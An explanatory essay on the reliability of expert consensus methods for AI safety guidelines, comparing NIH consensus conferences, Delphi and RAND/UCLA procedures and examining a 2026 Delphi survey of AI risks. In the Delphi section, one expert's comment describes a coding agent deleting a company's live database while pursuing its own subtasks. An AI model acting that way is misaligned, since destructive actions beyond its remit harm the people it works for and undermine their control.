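# How reliable are expert consensus procedures for setting AI safety guidelines?

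## What consensus procedures are and what reliability means

A consensus procedure is an organised way to combine several experts' judgements into one agreed statement or set of recommendations. Doctors have long used such procedures to write guidelines, which are published recommendations for practitioners that usually have no legal force in themselves. Governments, standards bodies and research groups now use them to write guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI) safety, on questions such as which dangers a company should test a new model for and what it should do if the model fails a test.

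Bodies that set AI safety guidelines turn to experts because firm evidence comes late. AI systems change quickly, and evidence about their risks takes time to collect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench a useless rule if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in its *Preliminary Report* (2026), also warned that clear evidence may arrive only once it is too late to act on it.

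Medicine has long faced a milder form of this problem. In *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development*, a review for the UK's National Health Service, Murphy, Black and colleagues (1998) observed that few areas of health care have enough research to settle what a doctor should do, and that some may never have it, so someone has to make a judgment. The single best expert could do so, but someone must first identify that person, and colleagues may not take one person's word for it. A group has wider experience and more authority, and it filters out individual quirks, though Murphy and colleagues add that it sometimes does so wrongly. But only one member can speak at a time, people go along with others even when judging the length of a line, and the wish to agree can end a discussion before anyone has considered the alternatives. Formal methods are designed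 to limit these problems.

### Four formal methods, and the usual one in AI

In the Delphi method, the members never meet. Organisers send each member a questionnaire, often after an opening round in which members propose what it should cover. The organisers then send back a summary of the group's answers, preferably with the reasons people gave, and each member can compare it with their own answers and revise them. After two or more rounds, the organisers combine the answers statistically. RAND, an American research institute, developed the method in the late 1940s and early 1950s to explore whether experts agree, rather than to bring them to agreement. It was first used to forecast new technologies. Medical researchers later used it to set research priorities and settle definitions, though rarely for clinical guidelines. In AI, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri,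 Graham and colleagues, 2026) used it to collect ratings from 272 experts.

The members of a nominal group meet and follow set rules. They first write down their ideas alone. A facilitator then takes one idea at a time from each person in turn until nobody has any left, and the group discusses every idea. Members vote or rate in private, sometimes talk and vote again, and the organisers add up the results. Delbecq and Van de Ven, who devised the technique, thought that ordinary committees focus on an early idea and neglect the rest, and that their members keep half-formed thoughts to themselves.

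A consensus conference resembles a public hearing. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) introduced the format to medicine in 1977. A panel of about ten people, typically researchers, clinicians, methodologists and a representative of the public, listens to a day and a half of presentations and testimony, then withdraws to write a statement answering five or six set questions. NIH screened panel members for financial and scientific conflicts of interest, and the experts who presented the data did not sit on the panel. The members settle the text through discussion, without a secret ballot or numerical scoring, and the statement may record a minority view.

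The RAND/UCLA method uses both a questionnaire and a meeting. RAND staff and clinicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed it to combine the scientific literature with expert opinion. About nine experts rate a long list of specific scenarios, such as an operation on a patient of a certain age with a certain severity of disease. A rating of 1 means that the risks greatly exceed the benefits, 5 that the two are about equal, and 9 that the benefits greatly exceed the risks. The experts first rate the scenarios alone, then see the collated ratings at a meeting, discuss them, and rate again in private. Each scenario's score is the median, or middle, rating.

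The panel then counts as having agreed if its ratings pass a numerical test called a consensus rule. In the version that Murphy and colleagues describe, a panel of nine has agreed if at least seven members rate within the same third of the scale (1–3, 4–6 or 7–9). It has disagreed if at least three members rate in the bottom third and at least three in the top. Other patterns fall in between. The method's developers called it a modified Delphi, but Murphy and colleagues class it as a modified nominal group, so a study's label is a poor guide to what its panel did.

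For most AI safety documents, a chair or small writing team instead produces a draft, sends it to reviewers or conference participants, and decides which of their comments to use in the final text. Examples include Bengio's report, the research agenda in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), and the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task).

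Murphy and colleagues compare methods on features such as private judgement, formal feedback and explicit rules for combining answers. Chair-led drafting does not routinely include any of these, and readers of the final text usually cannot tell how many reviewers objected to a paragraph or how strongly. By these criteria, it belongs with the informal committee. Surprisingly, the consensus conference does too, because its entries in the comparison match those of an informal group on every feature. The conference differed in holding a public hearing and choosing its panel carefully, but the members then reached agreement in private, much as any committee does.

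Little guidance exists on how to report what a chair does, even in medicine. In *Existing guidance on reporting of consensus methodology*, van Zuuren, Logullo and colleagues (2022) found 18 publications that comment on how well researchers report consensus procedures. Thirteen discussed the definition of consensus, but none defined the role of the chair or steering committee.

The main AI examples are these:

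| Procedure | Form | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Risk study by Saeri and colleagues | Delphi, three rounds | Ratings of 24 AI risks |
| International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues | Chair-led drafting with outside review | Summary of the science, without policy recommendations |
| Singapore Consensus, by Casper and colleagues | Team drafting with comments from participants | Priorities for safety research |
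| EU Code of Practice | Chair-led drafting with AI companies taking part | Voluntary rules for model providers |

### Three questions about reliability

Calling a panel's recommendation unreliable can mean that other experts would have decided differently, that the recommendation is wrong, or that someone with a stake in it improperly influenced it. Each claim requires separate evidence.

Reproducibility is the extent to which a second panel, chosen and run in the same way, gives the same answers. The direct way to test it is to convene a second panel. Reproducibility is easily confused with convergence, which is the narrowing of members' answers from one round to the next within a single panel. Murphy and colleagues found clear research evidence that repeated rounds tend to bring members closer together, but they considered it unclear whether closer answers are more accurate.

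Accuracy is how closely a panel's answers match the best evidence or later events, and it is much harder to test. Researchers can try a method on questions with known answers, such as the diameter of Jupiter, but a method that does well on those may do badly on treatment decisions. They can wait for later research, but a recommendation that a trial overturns ten years later may still have been the best possible at the time. It is quicker to compare the panel's answers with existing research or to check their internal logic. For example, if an operation prevents strokes, a panel should rate it higher for patients at greater risk of stroke. Murphy and colleagues also consider judging a guideline by whether people follow it, but find that hard to defend because uptake may have little to do with the quality of the decision. They describe consensus development as a way of making policy decisions,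 "not a scientific method for creating new knowledge", and warn that it may capture collective ignorance.

Freedom from undue influence is harder to define, because panel members are supposed to change one another's minds with good arguments. Influence is undue when the result depends on something other than evidence and reasons, such as a member's financial interest, a chair's rank or a sponsor's choice of what the panel reads. The test is whether the panel would have recommended the same thing if the interest had been absent and the evidence complete.

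Suppose a regulator asks nine experts to set a threshold for pausing deployment of a new AI model. In the test, novices attempt a dangerous laboratory task with and without the model's help, and the panel must decide how large a rise in their success rate should oblige the developer to hold the model back. The panel settles on 20 percentage points. The regulator convenes a second panel using the same procedure, and it also settles on 20. On this evidence the procedure is reproducible. But both panels read the same briefing, which described only one-hour sessions with an older model. Longer trials later show that a model that adds just 5 points in an hour can help a persistent novice complete the whole task, so both panels set the threshold too high.

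The developer might also have written the briefing and known about the longer trials. Comparing the two panels would not reveal this, since the same omission misled both. Conversely, employees of a rival firm might persuade a panel to lower its threshold to 5 points to delay a competitor's release. The panel would then have the right threshold but a serious problem of undue influence.

Agreement within the panel is a separate matter. Suppose the nine members rate the proposal "pause at 20 points" under the RAND/UCLA rule and give 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9. The median is 8 and only two ratings fall outside the top third of the scale (7 to 9), so the panel counts as agreeing. If one of the members who gave a 7 had given a 6, the median would still be 8, but three ratings would fall outside and the panel would not count as agreeing. A headline announcing that experts agree can therefore depend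 on one member changing a rating by one point, and on the rule the organisers chose.

Poor reproducibility limits how accurate panels can be on average, but good reproducibility does little to show that they are accurate. When two panels give different answers to the same yes-or-no factual question, one is right and the other is wrong. If they agree on 80 per cent of such questions, their average accuracy is therefore at most 90 per cent, which they reach if both are right wherever they agree. If both are wrong wherever they agree, their average accuracy is only 10 per cent.

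All of this assumes a question with a right answer, and setting the threshold is only partly that kind of question. How much a 20-point rise adds to the chance of a disaster is a technical question, which has an answer even if nobody knows it yet. How much added risk people should accept for the model's benefits is a question of value, and an answer to it can't be accurate in the same sense. Murphy and colleagues think the two kinds of question should in general go to different kinds of participant, and they note that people often ignore the distinction.

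### What medicine can and cannot tell us about AI

Their review is a main source of the medical evidence, so its limits matter. The team searched five databases. The Medline search alone returned 3,249 references, but most of these reported a panel's conclusions and did not examine how panels work. The team kept 177 research and review articles and organised them in a grid of 15 cells, which crossed three stages of the process (planning, individual judgement and group interaction) with five components (the questions, the participants, the information, the structure of the discussion and the way of combining judgements). They covered only six cells in detail. To choose these, they held a small consensus exercise, in which only two cells won unanimous support.

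Murphy and colleagues graded each conclusion A for clear research evidence, B for limited supporting evidence or C for experienced common-sense judgement, though they caution that the letters do not necessarily form a hierarchy. Of the 24 conclusions in their summary, four have an A, nine a B and eleven a C. The four A conclusions concern the influence of a member's medical specialty, convergence over repeated rounds, the effect of leaving out members with extreme views, and the statistics for reporting how far members differ. In 1998, much standard advice on running a panel, including the advice to find a good facilitator, rested on common sense. The team drew on psychology and forecasting where health care had few studies of its own, and the studies that did compare medical panels often compared only two.

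Medicine is nevertheless the best comparison available. Its panels answer practical questions under uncertainty, and their recommendations affect people's safety and financial interests. Researchers have also given separate panels the same medical questions and compared the results. Their findings about group behaviour, such as deference to status or specialists' preference for familiar treatments, probably apply fairly well to AI panels, because this behaviour depends more on people than on subject matter.

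Findings about accuracy carry over less well from medicine to AI. Randomised trials can show whether a treatment recommended by a panel helps patients, but there are few comparable trials of AI safety practices. Bengio and colleagues report that evidence on how well AI risk management works in the real world remains limited, partly because of a lack of incident reporting. A medical panel's good record may be due to the literature its members read, and an AI panel using the same method would not have comparable literature to draw on.

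AI also changes faster. Bengio and colleagues report that the best systems improve markedly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. The Singapore participants met in April 2025 and again in May 2026. In the second edition, they moved societal resilience (preparation for the failures and misuse that prevention misses) up to its own main heading. Two AI panels held a year apart may disagree only because the facts changed, so a fair test of reproducibility would need both panels to meet at about the same time and use the same material.

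The last difference is that a small group of AI developers keep much of what they know about their systems to themselves. They know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests, and they work with systems more capable than those they offer the public. Drug makers also know things about their products that outsiders do not, but regulators can demand trial data before a drug goes on sale. A medical panel can often exclude a company's employees and still read the company's trials. An AI panel that excludes developers' employees may lose the only people who have seen the evidence, but if it includes them, it has little means of checking what they leave out.

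## The NIH consensus conference and why it was retired

One way to avoid this problem is to let people with a stake in the answer give evidence to the panel but not sit on it, as the NIH consensus conference did. Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director when the programme began, took the idea from the Science Court, a 1970s proposal to have impartial scientists hear both sides of a technical dispute and rule on the facts. Jacoby (1993), in *Consensus Development at NIH*, points out that the conferences outlasted the proposal and that many other countries copied them. NIH retired its own conferences in 2013, after 36 years and several evaluations, so there is an unusually long record of how a neutral panel works in practice.

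### How a conference worked

In the 1980s NIH usually spent 12 to 15 months preparing a conference and three days holding it. Baratz describes the steps in *Background Paper for the Committee to Improve the NIH Consensus Development Program*. Choosing a topic took from two months to more than a year. Most suggestions came from NIH's research institutes, though Congress, other agencies and outside groups could also make them. The NIH office that ran the programme wanted topics that affected many people and were either in dispute or badly handled in practice. There also had to be enough evidence to settle the question, and the answer was not supposed to depend mainly on the panel's values.

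A planning committee of NIH staff, outside experts and the conference chair then wrote the questions, drew up the programme and recommended the speakers and the panel. Staff searched the literature to make sure that no panel nominee had ever published a position on the topic. They also ruled out federal employees.

About three months before the conference, panel members received the results of a literature search whose keywords and range of years an NIH coordinator had picked. They received the speakers' abstracts at least a month before the conference. The chair split the panel into subcommittees, one for each question, and each subcommittee brought an outline of its answer, in note form, to the conference.

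The panel met the day before the public session to go over these outlines. For the next day and a half, speakers talked for 15 to 30 minutes each, with about half an hour of discussion for every hour of talks. The audience, which ranged from 200 to 1,100 people, could ask questions and add information. The panel started drafting on the first evening. On the second afternoon it went back into closed session until it had agreed, sometimes into the early hours. NIH staff sat in to check statistics and to keep the statement within the office's rules, one of which barred recommendations aimed at specific agencies. On the third morning the chair read the draft aloud and took comments. The panel revised it in private and met the press that afternoon. Members then had about two weeks to suggest further changes, most of them stylistic.

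The biggest later change concerned the evidence. McGlynn, Kosecoff and Brook's *Format and Conduct of Consensus Development Conferences* compared ten programmes in nine countries at the end of the 1980s and found very little systematic effort to survey the literature. Most statements did not cite the studies behind them, so readers could not tell which studies had swayed the panel. In the NIH programme's final years, a research centre working for another federal agency prepared a systematic review, which searches for all the relevant studies and appraises them by a stated method. According to NIH's *About the Consensus Development Program*, the panel, which by then had 12 to 16 members, received the review about six weeks before the conference. Three of the 21 or so speakers presented it, and the others were specialists who might hold strong opinions. The conference lasted two and a half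 days. NIH put the panel's draft statement online on the last day and published the final text about six weeks later. In between, the panel could correct facts and wording but could not change its findings.

NIH also became stricter about which topics qualified for a consensus conference. It kept these conferences for subjects with strong evidence that doctors had not yet widely adopted. Where the evidence was weaker, it held a State-of-the-Science conference instead, as Kosolosky and Van Bouwel explain in *Explicating different ways of consensus making*.

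### The neutral jury

NIH had tried both balanced panels, with equal numbers of advocates for each side, and neutral panels, whose members had relevant skills but no published opinion on the topic. It settled on neutral panels because discussions among the advocates reportedly tended to "degenerate into unconstructive debate". The final rules allowed members to know the general field but excluded anyone who had published on the topic, taken a public position on it or held a financial or research interest in it.

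The format clearly made the panel more independent. Specialists tend to favour the treatments they practise, and nobody on the panel had to vote on a treatment they had built their career on. Apart from the chair, nobody served in more than one of the three groups that shaped the result (planners, speakers and panel). Readers who could not judge the evidence could see that the people who wrote the statement had little to gain from it. It is less clear how much this improved the recommendations, because none of the main evaluations put the same question to both a neutral panel and a balanced one.

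The panel's neutrality left it dependent on its witnesses. Jacoby, who had worked in the NIH office behind the programme, thinks NIH copied the Science Court but left out the procedure that made a neutral panel safe. In the court, each side's case manager was to reduce its arguments to statements of fact, then accept or challenge the other side's statements one by one. A mediator would try to settle the challenged statements, and any that remained in dispute would go to cross-examination. Speakers at an NIH conference, by contrast, gave talks as they would at any scientific meeting. They had no formal duty to test each other's claims, and the audience never had enough time to do so.

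The panel at the 1984 conference on cholesterol recommended that nearly everyone over the age of two eat less fat and cholesterol. One of its main pieces of evidence was a trial in which high-risk men took either a cholesterol-lowering drug or a placebo. The drug reduced the combined rate of coronary deaths and non-fatal heart attacks by 19 per cent, but it did not significantly reduce deaths from all causes. Critics whom Baratz cites objected to using a drug trial in high-risk men to justify a diet for women and children, though the panel had also relied on comparisons between populations and studies of migrants. Jacoby reports that opponents of cholesterol lowering were poorly represented among the speakers. A specialist on the panel who shared their doubts would probably have pressed the critics' objection during drafting, but a neutral panel had to recognise the problem itself.

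Something similar happened a year later, when a panel endorsed chemotherapy after breast cancer surgery. Levitt and colleagues, whose work Baratz describes, re-examined five of the papers the panel had used and found problems in the statistics or the conduct of the trials. They did not check the rest of the panel's evidence, so the conclusion may have been sound anyway. A systematic review partly fixes this, because people trained to find such flaws look for them before the panel meets.

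The consensus conference is less useful for conveying practical knowledge. In 1992 a panel endorsed keyhole surgery to remove the gallbladder as largely safe when performed by a competent surgeon. The technique was spreading fast, and patients needed to know how to find a surgeon who had mastered it. Jacoby complains that the panel neither helped them do this nor discussed the complications.

### Who set the agenda

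In their 1988 process evaluation, *Do Consensus Conferences Work?*, Wortman, Vinokur and Sechrest focused on the problem that a neutral panel can still be given slanted questions. They studied eight conferences held between 1980 and 1982, five of them as they happened, and reviewed archive material on nearly all of the 33 conferences held by then. They concluded that the choice of questions and panellists was biased, and that the format could not deal properly with controversial issues, although that was one of its main purposes.

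According to Baratz's summary of their work, five of the 84 questions that conference planners set between 1980 and 1982 dealt with economic, legal or ethical matters. Panellists and speakers were often acquaintances of NIH staff. For a conference on Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous childhood illness, the planners left out the question that parents most needed answered, which was whether aspirin was linked to the illness. Their rule was to stick to answerable questions, and they held that science had no answer to this one yet. The audience and some of the panel raised it anyway, and the panel had to add a short passage. Within a year another federal health agency issued a fairly definitive statement on the link.

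Observers disagree about the conference NIH held on liver transplantation in 1983. Three years earlier, staff at the responsible NIH institute had described the operation as largely experimental. The conference went ahead after pressure from Congress and heavy press coverage, much of it about sick children. Its questions were technical, but insurers were unlikely to pay for an experimental procedure, while an established treatment would have a claim to public money. Markle and Chubin (1987), in *Consensus Development in Biomedicine*, argue that the events leading up to the conference largely determined its outcome, and they describe NIH conferences in general as "formal and predictable". Jacoby counts the same conference among the few successes. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, needed an answer, the panel had a careful analysis of the evidence well in advance, and both sides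 were well represented. Medicare agreed to pay soon afterwards. Both accounts may be right, because Medicare's pending decision gave the statement influence and also gave many people outside the panel a reason to care about the outcome.

### Short nights and missing dissent

In 1990 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the US government on health, reviewed the programme at NIH's request. Its members relied on their expert judgement and earlier studies, and ran no experiment of their own. They criticised the agenda on much the same grounds as Wortman and his colleagues. In *Recommendations for Program Function*, the committee said that topics came largely from inside NIH and that the planning committee "greatly influences the outcome", since it drafted the questions and nominated both the panel and the speakers. The reviewers wanted someone from outside NIH to chair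 the planning, and wanted NIH to ask the public and professional bodies for questions.

The committee also worried that a panel with one night to write would reach conclusions it had not properly considered. It suggested conferences of up to four days, professional facilitators and statistical summaries of the evidence prepared beforehand. It did not want panels to arrive with a draft statement, because that might imply they had already made up their minds. Wortman and Vinokur had recommended such drafts in 1982 to reduce the pressure on the night session. The NIH institute responsible for child health went further. Its panels first met 12 to 18 months before the conference, wrote a full report on the literature and circulated it for criticism, then used the public session to test it. This cost more, but it seems the better arrangement. A panel may grow attached to its draft, but outsiders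 have months to find the mistakes in it, which they can't do when the panel writes its statement overnight.

According to the review, NIH had held more than 75 conferences by 1990, often on subjects picked because people disagreed about them, yet only two of the statements included a minority opinion. Panels had no standard definition of consensus, so readers could not tell whether a panel had agreed unanimously or a bare majority had worn the others down. The committee asked that every report define consensus, state the level of agreement and include any well-reasoned minority view.

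The design of the panels may partly explain the lack of dissent. Organisers who exclude everyone who has taken a position also exclude most of the people who would dissent. A neutral panel's agreement is therefore weak evidence that specialists agree, although the public could easily take a "consensus statement" to mean that they do.

### Arriving after the argument

Jacoby also complains that the conferences often came too late. By the time a panel discussed CAT scanning in 1981, hospitals had already settled how to use it. The breast cancer panels of 1979 and 1980 considered operations that surgeons had already discredited. The philosopher Miriam Solomon goes further, arguing that the experts had usually agreed before NIH convened a panel, so the conference only formally announced their conclusion. Kosolosky and Van Bouwel reply that she examined only two conferences closely and never showed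 that they were typical. They also ask why NIH's panel on breast cancer screening in 1977 and a Danish panel in 1983 reached different conclusions if such panels only repeat what experts already think. That is a fair question, but the panels met six years apart in different health systems, which could explain the difference.

Evidence on what doctors did gives Solomon some support. In *Changing Medical Practice Through Technology Assessment*, Kanouse, Brook and colleagues (1989) evaluated the programme's effects for RAND, partly by comparing the records of 2,770 patients at ten hospitals in Washington state with the recommendations of four panels. Sox, in *Effectiveness Research and Changing Physician Practice Patterns*, gives results for four of the recommendations. The figures are the percentage of cases in which doctors did what the panel recommended, before and after it made the recommendation.

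| Recommendation | Second year before the conference | Year before | Year starting nine months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the breast and the lymph nodes in the armpit for early breast cancer | 74 | 79 | 84 |
| Test each breast tumour for oestrogen receptors | 54 | 78 | 86 |
| Let low-risk women attempt labour after an earlier caesarean | 6 | 11 | 29 |
| X-ray the heart's arteries at first admission for unstable angina | 14 | 29 | 24 |

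Sox regards the receptor test as the one case here in which the conference seemed to make a difference, because compliance was significantly higher afterwards than in the whole period before. But 24 points of the 32-point increase came before the panel met, and an already rising trend would pass the same statistical test. The researchers detected no effect of the conference on labour after a caesarean, although the change there looks more impressive. Over all the criteria they studied, compliance rose more slowly after the conferences than before them, and it was still below 50 per cent for six of the 11 criteria in the year that followed.

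Some of the panels' recommendations therefore endorsed what most doctors already did, while others asked for changes that most doctors did not make. The format is not wholly to blame. Sox also describes a study by Fineberg, who looked for the influence of published research on medical practice and found strong evidence of it in only two of ten usable cases. If randomised trials often fail to change doctors' habits, it will be hard for a statement summarising them to do so.

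### Retirement

NIH closed the programme in 2013, after issuing more than 160 statements. The official reason, given in the NIH Office of Disease Prevention's *Consensus Development Program*, was that many other organisations reviewed medical evidence by then, including the US Preventive Services Task Force and the Cochrane Collaboration. Few had done so when the programme began. NIH replaced the programme with Pathways to Prevention, which identifies gaps in research.

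The official account does not mention the criticisms of the format, so how much they influenced the decision is a guess. The account does fit with how the programme had changed. Once a separate centre reviewed the evidence and NIH accepted only topics on which the evidence was already strong, much of the intellectual work was done before the panel met. Other bodies could do that work without holding a public hearing or working through the night. As early as 1985, Michael Oliver, a critic of the cholesterol conference, had suggested replacing the three-day event with a small standing committee or a two-year review. The Preventive Services Task Force is roughly what he proposed.

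### What an AI jury would need

The design is still attractive for AI because a company's engineers could tell the panel what they had seen in their own models without voting on the rules. But independent panel members may be harder to find than they were in medicine. NIH could exclude everyone who had published on a treatment because there were plenty of competent statisticians and doctors in other specialties. In AI safety, many of the people who can read a technical evaluation have worked for a developer, taken funding from one or argued in public about regulation.

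Organisers would probably have to recruit from neighbouring fields. In the earlier example of a threshold for pausing a model's release, biostatisticians and laboratory safety officers could judge whether the trial with novices was well designed. They would find it harder to tell whether the testers had brought out the model's full capabilities. The panel would need some machine-learning expertise, preferably from more than one person. The Institute of Medicine warned against panels that have to defer to a single member on a crucial point.

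A harder problem is how little anyone has measured of what works in AI risk management. Under NIH's later rules, this would have ruled out a consensus conference on many questions in the field. They would have gone instead to a State-of-the-Science conference, where the panel can often only list what still needs to be found out. But if organisers wait for better evidence, specialists may already have agreed without a jury. And if a conference takes 12 to 15 months to prepare, the evidence review may describe models that companies have already replaced. A jury would do better with questions whose answers last longer, such as how to run a fair test, than with questions about what current models can do.

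The Science Court's designers did not want it to accept money from an agency that was party to the dispute. Jacoby faults NIH for ignoring this principle, because it both sponsored the conferences and received their results, and it tended to choose topics that suited its own research interests. An AI company that paid for a jury would have a much more obvious interest in the verdict than NIH did. So would a government that wants to attract AI investment, or a regulator that has already announced the rule it prefers. A scientific academy with general public funding, no rules to defend and no models to sell would come closer to what the court's designers wanted.

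Such an academy would have trouble getting the facts, however. Cross-examination is of limited use when a witness from an AI company can withhold the files. Regulators and governments are the most likely to have the power to demand them, but they usually have a stake in the answer.

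## The Delphi method, step by step, in a study of AI risks

Organisers who cannot find a dozen neutral jurors can instead use the Delphi method, in which they question a few hundred experts who already hold opinions, keep the answers anonymous and count them. The method began at RAND, and Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, who worked there, published an experiment with it in 1963. Because the experts never meet, nobody has to contradict a senior colleague or interrupt a talkative one.

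The AI risk study that Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026 follows the usual Delphi steps, and its supplement shows where an organiser's choices can change the result.

### Finding the experts

The team, based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland and funded by an Australian bank, accepted anyone with two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. They emailed people from a database they had compiled, asked participants to nominate colleagues, posted a public form on which people could nominate themselves, and approached others through professional networks. They could track responses only for the database and participants' nominations, through which they invited 826 people, of whom 163 (20 per cent) completed the survey. As many as 109 of the 272 experts may have come through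 the other routes, and nobody knows how many people ignored those invitations. Saeri and colleagues accept that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts.

The experts also chose which of the 24 risks they knew enough about to rate, averaging about eight each. Of the 272 experts, the number who rated a given risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Each severity estimate therefore comes only from people who consider themselves knowledgeable about that risk, and they may be especially worried about it.

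Of the 227 experts who named a type of employer, nine worked for a frontier AI company (a developer of the most advanced models) and 30 for other companies. Company employees therefore made up 17 per cent of this group, while 45 per cent came from universities. The paper gives no separate results for company employees, so readers can't tell whether they answered differently from the other experts.

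### Three rounds of questions

Six experts tested a draft of the questionnaire while thinking aloud. In the first round, in September 2025, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for each risk, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments continue as they are, and again assuming that both make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risk. They also rated, on scales from 1 to 5, how vulnerable various industries and groups of people were, and how much responsibility groups such as developers, regulators and users had for dealing with each risk.

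In October, the team sent the experts histograms of the answers, other experts' anonymous comments and a summary of those comments, and invited everyone to revise their ratings. The team did the same in November. The supplement's only example of feedback on severity comes from the third round, so the experts may have had just one chance to revise those estimates.

Murphy and colleagues found limited research support for sending back reasons as well as numbers. The team sent back reasons generously, but a language model helped write the summaries. The summary for the risk that AI systems pursue goals of their own mentioned that some experts thought AI had no real goals. One member quoted that line and argued that a coding agent that deletes a company's live database while working through its own list of subtasks is pursuing a goal that conflicts with a human one. The member was responding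 to the model's paraphrase, and any argument it left out would have reached only those who read the full comments. A Delphi panel has no chair to sum up the discussion, so the writer of the summary does part of that job.

To save time, the team pre-filled each later questionnaire with the expert's earlier answers. An unchanged rating may therefore reflect a firm opinion or just a wish to finish. The published comments show that some experts did reconsider their ratings. After reading others' comments, one changed their rating of schools and universities from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable to the risks of many AI agents interacting. Another disagreed with the panel about how exposed the property business is to false information, but kept their rating because scams there are already common.

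The team picked these comments as illustrations, and neither the paper nor the supplement reports how far ratings moved between rounds. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the final agreement already existed in September, when the experts hadn't yet seen each other's answers and any shared view had been reached separately. Seeing the histograms may have brought later ratings closer together without making them more accurate.

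### People who drop out

By the third round 58 experts had dropped out, leaving 214 (79 per cent) who completed the whole study. Many of the experts are among the paper's authors, which may have encouraged them to finish.

Dropouts can create agreement without anyone changing their mind. *Expert Consensus on the Nutrition Care Process in Guatemalan Hospitals*, a small medical Delphi study, started with 16 members and had 11 in its second round and 12 in its third. An item needed the agreement of 70 per cent of those taking part, which meant 12 votes in the first round but eight in the second. Suppose 11 of 16 members support a proposal, which is 69 per cent and just short of the threshold. If one of the five opponents then drops out, support rises to 11 out of 15, or 73 per cent, and the proposal passes. In a panel as large as Saeri's, one departure hardly matters, but losing 58 people mostly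 from one side could. Organisers can check for this by comparing the first-round answers of those who left with the answers of those who stayed.

### What the experts predicted

Assuming nobody makes new efforts, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity on the five-level scale, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for each average in brackets.

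| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new efforts | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

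With pragmatic efforts, five risks stayed above 10 per cent: three of the risks in the table, plus environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). All 24 risks stayed at or above 5 per cent.

The order within the top five means little, since only 0.05 of a point separates first place from fifth. It is also uncertain whether false information belongs above the 10 per cent line, because its interval extends below it. Saeri and colleagues chose 10 per cent only as a reference level for comparing risks, and they say that small changes to the definition of catastrophe could move some risks across it. Readers cannot combine the 18 figures to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the team did not ask about that and the risks are probably correlated.

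These probabilities are also averages, and the team did not test them for consensus. An average of 20 per cent could come from ten experts who all said 20, or from eight who said 5 and two who said 80. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were, especially for risks with few historical precedents, such as dangerous capabilities or AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. The confidence intervals don't show this disagreement because they describe the uncertainty in the average, not the spread of individual answers. Murphy and colleagues recommend reporting that spread, and they generally prefer the median, which a few extreme answers barely affect. Practised forecasters tend to give lower probabilities for extreme outcomes than subject experts do.

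The experts agreed even less about what worried them most. Each could choose up to three of the 24 risks, and 27 per cent chose the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks. If everyone had picked three at random, about 12.5 per cent would have chosen each risk. The choices did not always match the severity ratings. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth for severity. Everyone could choose any risk, but only self-declared specialists had rated each risk's severity.

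### What counts as agreement

The team did apply a consensus rule to the ratings of vulnerability and responsibility. At least 90 per cent of ratings had to fall within one point of the median, and more than 60 per cent had to be exactly on it. Suppose 100 experts rate how responsible developers are for some risk. Sixty-two give a 5, 29 give a 4, six give a 3 and three give a 2. The median is 5, with 62 per cent of ratings on it and 91 per cent within one point, so the panel has reached consensus. If three of those who gave a 4 had given a 3, only 88 per cent would be within one point, and there would be no consensus. Both sets of ratings would easily meet the rule from the Guatemalan study, under which 70 per cent of experts must give a 4 or a 5.

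The paper is inconsistent about the rule. The 60 per cent figure comes from the methods section, but the supplement has 50 per cent instead, and the notes to the figures include only the 90 per cent part. The table below applies each version to the two panels just described and to a third, in which 43 people give a 5, 52 give a 4 and five give a 3.

| Rule | 62 fives, 29 fours, 6 threes, 3 twos | 62 fives, 26 fours, 9 threes, 3 twos | 43 fives, 52 fours, 5 threes |
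|---|---|---|---|
| 90% within one point of the median, over 60% on it | Consensus | No consensus | No consensus |
| 90% within one point, over 50% on it | Consensus | No consensus | Consensus |
| 90% within one point | Consensus | No consensus | Consensus |
| 70% give a 4 or 5 | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |

Nobody in the third panel answered below 3, so it is arguably the most united, but it fails the strictest version because its members split between two neighbouring answers.

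The version of the rule also affects how to interpret one of the study's findings. Where the median was 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), 81 per cent of the vulnerability ratings for particular groups reached consensus. Where it was 3 ("moderately vulnerable"), only 14 per cent did. Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree about who is highly exposed but differ over the middle of the scale. But 5 is the highest possible rating, so the median can be 5 only if more than half the panel gave a 5. Such an item automatically passes the 50 per cent test and is close to passing the 60 per cent one. A panel that splits 30, 40 and 30 between 2, 3 and 4 fails both tests, even though everyone is within one point of the median. Some of the gap between 81 and 14 per cent may therefore come from the rule. If the team counted only the 90 per cent part, the gap is more convincing, because that part is easier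 to pass in the middle of the scale, where it allows three different ratings instead of two.

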